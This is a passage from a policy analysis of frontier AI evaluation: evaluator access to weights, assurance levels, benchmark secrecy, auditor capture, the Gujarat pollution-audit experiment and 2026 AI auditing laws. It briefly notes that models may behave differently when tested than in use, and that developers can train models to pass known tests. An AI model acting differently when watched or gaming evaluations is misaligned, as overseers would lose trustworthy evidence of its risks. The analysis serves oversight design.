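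Evaluators can use documents, training records and interviews with staff to check a developer's claims about its own conduct, such as that it filtered dangerous material out of the training data, followed its release policy or ran a test as described. For training data, Charnock and colleagues describe a range of access, from a list of excluded topics to a detailed breakdown of the data, which the evaluator may also search under controlled conditions. For internal tests, the minimum is an unsupported assertion. OpenAI once told the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, and METR had to accept this without evidence. Full reports of every internal test would make it harder for a company to show only the flattering ones, but would still leave out anything it had concealed or never written down.

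| Access | Developer's claim that an evaluator can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the product | The product refuses certain requests | What the model could do if someone got past the safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards removed | The model is of little use for a dangerous task even without safeguards | Abilities that need better prompting or further training to appear |
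| Fine-tuning | The model lacks an ability, and modification won't easily bring it out | Whether a failed attempt reflects the model or the evaluator's skill |
| Weights and internal computations | The model has no hidden weakness or concealed ability of a known kind | How the company trained the model and how it uses it |
| Documents, training records and staff | The company followed its policies and reported its tests fairly | Anything the company hid or did not record |

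### What an evaluator can't learn from the weights

An evaluator with a complete copy of the weights would still know little about how the developer uses the model. The developer's engineers may run the same weights with fewer safeguards and more tools than customers get. The software around a model can also change its performance considerably, and models may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

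A set of weights belongs to only one version of a model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the four weeks before release that evaluators test something different from what goes on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing a statistical signature for each model, so that auditors can confirm that the released version is the one they examined. Even then, an update could make an accurate finding misleading within days.

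The weights also reveal little about training decisions. An evaluator might discover from the weights that a model contains a lot of information about toxins, but not whether anyone at the company warned about this or why managers overruled any warning.

No form of access can determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two evaluators agree that a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous chemical from 1% to 3%. They may still disagree about whether that is acceptable, one because the danger has tripled and the other because 97% of novices still fail. In the notation for drift, better access helps evaluators estimate *e*, the change in a threshold that new evidence justifies. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and developers can press for a lenient one as easily as before.

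### Levels of assurance

Because a model is only part of the risk, Brundage and colleagues sort audits into levels by how much confidence each justifies in the company as a whole. They mainly have private auditors in mind, but the same levels could describe a government's work.

| Assurance | Typical access and duration | What auditors could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Queries to several versions, classifiers on or off, a few documents; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
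| Moderate | Some internal computations, safety documents, interviews; months | Careless practice; selective reporting of tests | $1 million or more |
| High | White-box access and authority to examine any decision; several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous checks, short-notice inspections, tests of the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

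At the limited level, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At the moderate level, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and repeat a sample of the company's internal tests. The step from limited to moderate is most relevant to soft capture, in which an evaluator relays the developer's weaker evidence to save itself work.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought limited assurance was already achievable and expected moderate assurance to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market. If a moderate audit does cost $1 million, ten audits a year would have used up CAISI's entire reported allocation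 of $10 million.

Evaluators are often limited more by time than by access. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run the tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Extra documents also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

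### What better access is worth

In the running example, an evaluator's signal about a developer's costs was right 80% of the time. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model could learn more about those costs by trying a round of safety work itself and seeing how much effort it takes. The weights don't show the costs directly, and company records would help even more. Suppose access to the weights and test tools raises the signal's accuracy to 85%.

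When the signal indicates low costs, the government is now surer of it and cuts the high-cost contract to about 4.7 rounds of safety work, where it previously offered 8. When the signal indicates high costs, the contract rises slightly, from 15.5 rounds to 15.6. A low-cost developer's rent is twice the number of rounds in that contract, so on average it falls from 19 to about 12.6:

0.85 × 9.33 + 0.15 × 31.29 ≈ 12.6

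The public surplus rises from 132.25 to about 133.84. The government should therefore pay up to 1.59 for the better access.

Access can also lower *m*, the evaluator's cost of producing its own signal. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires settings that engineers often spend weeks or months refining, so an evaluator with the developer's code avoids repeating that work. But deeper access can raise *m* by making more elaborate tests possible, as the cost of the higher assurance levels suggests.

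Access to model weights and test tools doesn't help if the evaluator still forwards the developer's study, which was right only 60% of the time. If the evaluator is paid the same either way, forwarding the study saves it *m*, however small *m* is. Unused access can do harm, because a government that knows how good the access is will trust the report more.

| Source of the signal | Accuracy the government assumes | True accuracy | Rent of a low-cost developer | Public surplus, before paying the evaluator |
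|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own tests, old access | 0.8 | 0.8 | 19 | 132.25 |
| Evaluator's own tests, better access | 0.85 | 0.85 | 12.6 | 133.84 |
| Developer's study passed on, old access | 0.8 | 0.6 | 22 | 127.56 |
| Developer's study passed on, better access | 0.85 | 0.6 | 18.1 | 123.08 |

Better access leaves the public 1.59 better off if the evaluator uses it and 4.48 worse off if the evaluator doesn't. With a misplaced assumption of 0.85, a high-cost developer does an average of 11.3 rounds of safety work, compared with 14 if there were no report.

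However, access makes it cheaper for the government to reward independent work. When testing cost 1 and the evaluator's accuracy was 0.8, the government had to offer a bonus of 5 for a correct report. This cost 4 on average and left the public with 128.25, less than the 130 it gets with no report. If access raises accuracy to 0.85, doing its own tests improves the evaluator's chance of being right by 25 percentage points instead of 20, so a bonus of 4 is enough. The government pays it 85% of the time, for an average cost of 3.4, and the public keeps 130.44. If access also halves the cost of testing, the public keeps 132.14. A ministry that negotiates for better access but leaves its evaluator's incentives unchanged would miss this benefit.

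### Who owns the test

An evaluator with excellent access to a model may still use a test that someone else built. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark published in autumn 2026, shows how governments and companies can divide this work. Scale AI, which builds AI tests for public and private customers, developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Many of the answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models.

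Scale found that models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

A benchmark from an outside company is better than tests that developers write for themselves. But the results are Scale's own, and readers would need to know whether any of the models belonged to its customers or shareholders. If CAISSI's staff can't write and check such questions without help, it could also end up depending on a contractor instead of on developers. Scale has offered to repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, which would be useful but would also give one company a large share of the government's testing.

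Keeping test questions secret matters as much as who writes them. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to the models, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test instead of the subject. Keeping the questions off the internet is only a partial solution, because anyone who tests a closed model through the developer's ordinary connection sends every question to the developer's computers, and the company could keep a copy unless it had agreed not to. Casper and colleagues note that a developer that knows the test can train its model to do well on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. An evaluator that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, which keeps the questions from the developer even if nobody looks inside the model.

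Even secret tests become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risks. An evaluator therefore needs staff or a supplier to keep writing harder questions, and software to run them. UK AISI built its own software, Inspect, which Paskov and colleagues describe as a starting point for tests that different organisations can run on different models.

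Computing time can affect a test's result as much as the questions do. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 10% of attempts. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points after 50 attempts and less than one after 5,000. A developer that pays for the computing, or limits how many queries an evaluator may send, could leave the result too imprecise to act on without interfering in the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend generous query limits and enough computing power to rerun tests. An evaluator that pays for its own computing is in a stronger position because it doesn't have to ask the developer for more.

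A score of 67% does not by itself show whether a model is too dangerous to release, so someone must also set a pass mark. Fenkell rightly said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. But a developer could accept a hard, secret test written by an independent author and concentrate its lobbying on the pass mark.

### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Developers have good reasons to be careful with weights. They can't recall a stolen model, just as they can't recall an openly released one. Giving the government a copy creates a second target for thieves. If each site had a 5% chance of losing the weights in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one site losing them would be 9.75%.

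Model weights may be less secure at the developer's own site than at a government's. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached the third of five levels on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. At that level, he wrote, a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. He also thought that government tests before release might eventually require the weights themselves.

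For most purposes, though, an evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the evaluator can run any white-box method through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The connection would be difficult to design because seemingly harmless outputs can reveal a lot about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and parts of its design. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer considers a request too risky.

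Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors routinely work at the sites they inspect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. A newer option is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which an evaluator can run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and UK AISI have tested such a system from OpenMined, which develops privacy software. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials involved only small systems not in commercial use, so they don't yet show that the method would work for a frontier model.

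Trade secrets are harder to protect with technology, because evaluators remember what they see. Someone who examines several developers could carry an idea from one to another without meaning to. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and dividing the work so that nobody sees everything would reduce this risk. Casper and colleagues add that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who may take more knowledge with them than an auditor would.

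Some appeals to secrecy also suit companies that prefer light scrutiny. In 2021, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But trade-secret law often prevents disclosure, as Singh and colleagues observe, and some regulators will have to rely on queries alone.

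Delay is the most straightforward drawback. Twenty working days is a long time when a rival may release a better model next month, and the developer's engineers have to support the evaluators throughout. Charnock and colleagues propose access in stages, with query access for minor updates, fine-tuning access for large improvements and white-box access for leaps in ability. Evaluators could also start on versions saved during training and leave only a final check for the last few weeks. The weakness of staged access is that someone has to decide which updates are minor, and if the developer decides, it will have another standard to interpret in its own favour.

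### Closer access and dependence

Many of these safeguards keep the evaluator close to the developer. An evaluator working on site uses the company's building and computers, needs help from its engineers, and may reveal through its questions what it suspects. After months there, it may also come to share the staff's view of which problems matter, and this risk would be greater for evaluators with permanent desks on site.

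Deeper access is also worth more to the evaluator, so the threat of losing it is stronger. Suppose an evaluator finds half of a model's serious faults with queries alone and 90% with white-box access. In the earlier example, an evaluator with a 50% chance of losing voluntary access after a damaging report published 55% of its damaging findings. If white-box access is worth twice as much to it, the same formula implies it will publish 10%. The public would then hear about 28% of the faults with query access and 9% with white-box access. If the law guaranteed access and nothing else held the evaluator back, the public would hear about 50% and 90%.

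These numbers are invented and leave out the faults that a developer repairs after a private warning. UK AISI's experience is more encouraging, since UK AISI has seen details of developers' safeguards and the developers' system cards still list weaknesses it found. But the example supports the worry about dependence where access is voluntary. The developer also loses more from independent tests when the evaluator is more accurate. In the running example, a low-cost developer loses 3 in rent if an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.8 does its own tests instead of forwarding the company's study. At an accuracy of 0.85 it loses 5.5, so it would have reason to offer a larger favour to prevent the tests.

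An evaluator can have deep access to a model without being close to the people who built it. With a copy of the weights and its own computers and questions, it could work for months without speaking to the developer. An evaluator that can only query the model through the developer's servers sees much less and is more dependent, because the developer can cut it off in a minute. However, giving the evaluator a copy of the weights also gives thieves a second target. A government that leaves the weights on the developer's servers for security therefore needs a legal right to the connection and a testing environment that the company can't monitor. The EU AI Office can already demand access to a model for evaluation, while UK AISI and CAISI would have to ask for both.

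## Evaluators chosen and paid by developers

A government that lacks the staff or access to test frontier models can set the goal and leave the testing to private auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading version of this idea. The state chooses the safety outcomes and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to certify that developers achieve them. In most versions, the developer chooses its own IVO and pays it.

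### The case for private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to its safety standards. Supporters of such schemes argue that private verifiers work closer to the technology than legislators do, and that competition gives them a reason to keep their methods current.

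Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a private body oversees developers and checks whether they have met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a participating developer's models could not sue the developer for damages. The government would authorise several such bodies, which could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

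Ball would have these private bodies oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and a threshold that describes today's frontier will soon cover systems that are much more ordinary. Overseeing the company would also include models it uses only internally. A private body could pass safety information between competitors who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

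Having several private bodies offers some protection against capture, because winning over one does not give a developer influence over the others. This protection is weaker when a developer can choose its auditor, because it then needs to win over only one.

### How the applied standard can fall

Suppose the law requires that an auditor fail to get past a model's safeguards after "reasonable effort". One auditor takes this to mean 200 hours of attempts and charges $1 million. Another takes it to mean 50 hours and charges $400,000. The first has a 60% chance of finding a way through and the second 25%. If a failed audit delays the release and costs the developer $20 million, its expected costs in millions are

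200 hours: 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 13

50 hours: 0.4 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.4

The stricter auditor can't win this client by cutting its price, since the developer would expect to lose $12 million even if the audit were free, so it has to shorten the test. The other auditor can then offer 20 hours, and so on. The standard that auditors apply has fallen by at least nine-tenths, even though the written standard still requires reasonable effort and nobody has falsified a result or asked the government for anything.

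A developer that expects to pay for missed faults will choose differently. Let *C* be what a missed fault would later cost it, in millions. The 50-hour test is 35 percentage points more likely to miss one, so the developer prefers the 200-hour test if

0.35 × *C* > 13 − 5.4

which means a *C* of more than about $22 million. With *C* at $30 million, the developer would hire the strict auditor. If a certificate from either auditor protected it from half of that cost, *C* would fall to $15 million and it would hire the lenient one. Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection could therefore weaken the developer's own reason to want a thorough audit. His protection covers only misuse by customers, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, so much depends on how strictly the government supervises the private bodies.

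The government's main weapon is the auditor's licence. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and finds a fault in one client's model. If it reports the fault, that client leaves and *n* − 1 remain. If it hides the fault, it keeps all *n* unless the government finds out, which happens with probability *k* and costs it the licence. An auditor that cares only about money reports the fault if

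*n* − 1 > *n*(1 − *k*), or *k* > 1/*n*

With 15 clients, a detection probability of 7% is enough. With two clients it has to exceed 50%, and with one client no probability is high enough. This is a problem for frontier AI, where the only possible clients are a few developers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor selection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid, then measured whether the auditors reported more honestly.

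Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors apparently never took the measurements.

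The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half stayed in the usual system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks;
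- in the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the usual system. For airborne particles, auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The repeat checks found no such cluster in true emissions, so the pattern cannot be explained by plants skilfully controlling their emissions or by the regulator setting the limit where industry could just meet it.

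| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in that range according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between audit and repeat check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still placed suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Auditing firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. This result is useful for designing audit systems because it shows that the same auditors reported more honestly when their incentives changed, which can't be explained by the selection of more honest auditors.

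Pollution also fell: about six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than other plants. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings from the other plants are capped, but there is good evidence that those readings were genuine. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

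Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts reinforce each other. Repeat checks alone would do little if an auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to win its next client, and higher pay alone would let auditors pocket the money or share it with the plants. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. But nobody randomised that change, so something else could have caused the jump.

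The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and its benefits were tentatively estimated at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit-rating agencies, which are well-known firms in a richer market, have a similar conflict of interest because the company selling a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

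Two agencies might disagree because they use different methods, but that does not obviously explain why they would disagree more about more valuable clients. Large clients may be harder to rate for other reasons, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. It still suggests that the Gujarat problem was not limited to cheap audits in a developing economy. Duflo and colleagues think a market with only a few auditors should encourage honesty, because each has a valuable reputation to protect, but they add that in recent American history reputation has not been enough without government oversight.

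### What carries over to AI

The incentive to please the client carries over most easily to AI auditing. An AI auditor that hopes for next year's contract is in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat, with more money at stake. Central payment also looks practical, since a government could collect a levy from developers and pay auditors from that pool.

Random assignment is harder to arrange for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure the particles from a boiler. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and some may specialise in one danger, such as cyberattacks. If only three auditors were qualified, random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but each auditor would know that it might soon be assigned the same developer again. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's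 systems, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

The repeat checks depended on a settled way of measuring pollution. Auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures at the same outlet, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest AI auditors, however, can easily disagree because one thought of a better prompt. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a state registry of AI auditors, telling legislators that the field lacks objective standards for judging an auditor's quality and that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that would rather avoid new rules, but she was right that the field lacks such standards.

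An accuracy bonus based on agreement with a checker could even do harm while the tests remain unsettled. If an auditor found a new way around a model's safeguards and the checker, using familiar methods, missed it, the auditor would lose the bonus for doing better work. Auditors would soon learn to run only the tests they expected the checker to run. The checker could avoid this by examining the auditor's evidence and counting any fault it can reproduce. That would reward auditors for the faults they find, but the checker would still need to do its own search to catch an auditor who hadn't looked very hard.

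An audit also changes little unless someone acts on it. The year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. Plants risked closure if they didn't submit an audit, but about three in ten still filed no report in a typical year. Some had closed or were probably exempt, but the data suggest that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the usual system. AI developers could avoid audits much more easily under a voluntary scheme.

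### The arrangements of 2026

California adopted two laws on private AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has the necessary expertise and is free from control by the companies it assesses. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

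An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This forbids a developer from paying only for a pass, but the developer can still give next year's contract to someone else after a bad report, which was the problem in Gujarat. Each applicant also proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated IVOs could differ as much as the 200-hour and 50-hour auditors. The agency can reject a method that is too weak under its criteria, but it has to write those criteria with working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

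An earlier draft of the law was much more generous to developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes how it would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, unless the injured person could show otherwise. The non-profit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, turned Ball's ideas into model legislation and backed the bill. AI Frontiers counted the bill as having failed, but the legislature removed the presumption and passed a rewritten version. Courts may now consider an audit without treating it as conclusive. In the earlier example, a certificate reduces *C* by less than it would have under the draft, so developers have more reason to want a strict audit.

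The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Starting in January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor. The summary mentions no system for assigning auditors or paying them centrally, so companies presumably still choose their own auditors.

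The rules on auditors' employment became looser before the bill became law. An earlier draft, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit. Auditors must also avoid relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might cover a recent employer. But an auditor who hopes for a job offer soon after the audit has nearly the same reason to be lenient as one who receives an offer during it.

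| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | The regulator; the plant can also switch |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | The plant and the regulator | The regulator; the plant cannot switch |
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay, whatever the result | No duty to publish audits; the state gets a yearly summary of each IVO's methods and changes in funding | The agency can end the designation; the developer can switch |
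| AB 1405 | The audited company, by default | The audited company, by default | The audited company | The agency, through the registry |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | Federal overseers | Presumably whoever grants the licence |

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further than California by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. AI Frontiers also describes a Connecticut law from spring 2026 that creates a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation, which seems to overlook Connecticut's law.

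Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Regular audits would give auditors steady work and let them learn a developer's systems. They would also make each client worth more, so an auditor that the developer could replace every year would have more to lose from a damaging report.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 also includes an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave the accord, which gives it something close to the power to dismiss the auditor, no matter how the parties choose one. Leaving would bring bad publicity, but only if the public knew why the company had left.

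### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers objects to developers choosing and paying their own verifiers, which it likens to hiring their own referees, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An auditor that misses a fault may keep a grateful client, but insurers would have their own capital at stake when they assess risk, because they may have to pay for the damage a missed fault causes.

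In the earlier example, a missed fault costs $30 million, and the 50-hour test is 35 percentage points more likely to miss it than the longer test. An insurer covering the whole loss would expect to pay $10.5 million more if the developer used the shorter test, and would raise the premium by at least that much. The longer test costs the developer only $7.6 million more, so the developer would choose it. It would have made the same choice if it had expected to pay the damages itself. Insurance therefore makes the biggest difference when a developer couldn't pay the damages or underestimates the risk of owing them.

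The incentive is weaker for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. It can also charge lower premiums than careful insurers and take their clients, much as a lenient auditor would. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so one with $5 billion has no financial reason to distinguish between a $5 billion accident and a $100 billion one. A government could require insurers to hold more capital, but it would then have to judge the size of the risk itself, which it had hoped to leave to the insurers.

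Insurers also care only about losses they can be required to cover. If the law protects developers from claims over customers' misuse, as Ball proposes, an insurer has no reason to test for it. Liability insurance would therefore work best for frequent, provable and moderately expensive harms, and worst for the catastrophes that government evaluators were created to look for.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

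In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator with access to meetings and records could learn things that can't be learned from a model's weights, such as which tests the company had dropped and whether managers had overruled a warning. The evaluator could also object before a decision was final. This could support the higher levels of assurance.

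Working inside a company does not guarantee an evaluator full access or the freedom to publish. An evaluator who needs permission to see each document will see only what the company wants to show, and one who needs permission to publish may be unable to report other findings. Since the pledges are voluntary, the company also decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement. An embedded evaluator is better informed than an ordinary auditor but may be easier to dismiss. A public contract could reduce this weakness by fixing the length of the appointment and requiring the company to explain why it ended the appointment early.

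Critics, including David Sacks, charge that METR, the evaluation group that Amodei named, is tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could matter even if METR never took a fee from Anthropic. A donor who owned Anthropic shares would gain from a lenient report on Anthropic or a harsh one on OpenAI, and evaluators might go easy on friends without noticing. A rule against accepting developers' money would solve neither problem. An evaluator would also need to disclose its large donors' holdings, forbid its staff to own shares in the companies they assess, and keep people from evaluating the work of close friends and recent employers.

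Such ties are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that any METR finding was wrong. The evidence of bias would be stronger if METR repeatedly missed faults in Anthropic's models that unconnected evaluators then found, but did not do so with other companies' models.

Replacing METR would not be simple either, because many people in this small field have worked for a developer, are funded by the same donors or know each other socially. A government that excluded everyone with a connection to any developer might find nobody qualified. It could more easily bar evaluators only from assessing companies they have ties to, and choose among the remaining evaluators itself. An evaluator with ties to Anthropic could then assess OpenAI, but it might be too harsh, so OpenAI would need a way to challenge its findings.

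## Rules that limit drift and ways to detect it

Assigning Gujarat's auditors to plants at random and paying them centrally made them more honest by removing their reason to please the plants. These measures would do little where an official can't follow a developer's argument or fears losing access to its next model. Each cause of drift needs its own remedy, and the evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

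| Remedy | Cause of drift it acts on | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Fear of losing the developer's consent | Security of weights and secrets; lawsuits | Mostly reasoning; little experience so far |
| Duty to publish and to label the developer's evidence | Silence about bad results; soft capture | Some details could help attackers | Mostly theory |
| Separate bodies for setting standards and testing | One body's control over both | Delay and extra staff | Mostly theory |
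| Two evaluators for every model | Leniency of either one | Twice the testing | Good data from American banks |
| Staff rotation | Friendship and shared outlook | Lost knowledge | Long use in nuclear inspection, but no comparison group |
| Limits on later jobs | Hope of a job | Harder recruitment | Good evidence of the problem, less of the cure |
| Better pay and training | Loss of able staff; arguments they can't follow | Money | Indirect data from banks |
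| Simpler rules | Arguments the regulator can't follow | Rules go out of date | Some data from banks |
| A public-interest group with the regulator's powers | Private understandings between regulator and firm | Secrecy is harder to keep | Mostly theory |

### Access, publication and labels

If evaluators have a legal right to test models, a developer can't respond to a damaging report by withholding its next model. The law would have to specify which versions evaluators may test and for how long, or a developer could comply by giving them one afternoon with the finished product. The EU has such a law but has had little time to enforce it.

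A developer may retaliate against an evaluator for choosing to publish a bad result. A duty to publish every result by a fixed date protects the evaluator by removing that choice. While testing is voluntary, though, developers with something to hide would expect publication and refuse the test, so the duty works best together with the right of access.

In the soft-capture example, an honest label on the developer's study was worth 2.6 to the public. The label should name who designed, ran and scored each test, and state how many tests the developer ran and how many it submitted. Those counts matter because a true but selective set of arguments was enough to mislead the bank regulator in the urn example. The law could require the evaluator to publish the verdict but let it withhold details that would help attackers, with an official outside the testing team deciding what to withhold.

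### Dividing the work

An evaluator that also sets the standard can keep a strict threshold and quietly make the test easier. If another body sets the threshold, the evaluator has to report its score against a threshold it can't change. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a partial separation for the American cyber framework, where the NSA's director now both sets the standard and evaluates against it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

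These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. The extra step would take time and resources, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. However, they depend on the Defense Department, so the proposal protects better against developers than against an administration that wants a particular answer.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a more general reason for separation in 1999. A regulator that knows everything about a firm can help it a great deal by staying silent. If two regulators each hold part of the information, neither one's silence helps the firm as much. In the earlier collusion example, an evaluator with proof of a developer's low costs could take away a rent of 30, so the developer could offer a favour worth up to 15. Suppose an honest second evaluator has a 50% chance of finding the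 same proof, and the developer must make its offer before it knows the outcome. The first evaluator's silence is then worth only 15 to the developer, so the largest favour it could offer is 7.5.

The developer could try to win over both evaluators, but it would have to reward each of them whenever both found the proof. *Flexible and Mandatory Banking Supervision* (De Chiara, Livio and Ponce, 2016) cites a 2012 model in which Boyer and Ponce apply the idea to banks and favour splitting supervision between independent authorities. The protection would be weaker if both evaluators answered to the same minister or hoped for jobs at the same company.

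### Two supervisors and the same banks

American banking provides the best evidence on what happens when two public bodies apply one standard. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since the mid-1990s, the state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns), which affects the bank's insurance premiums and whether it may merge or open branches.

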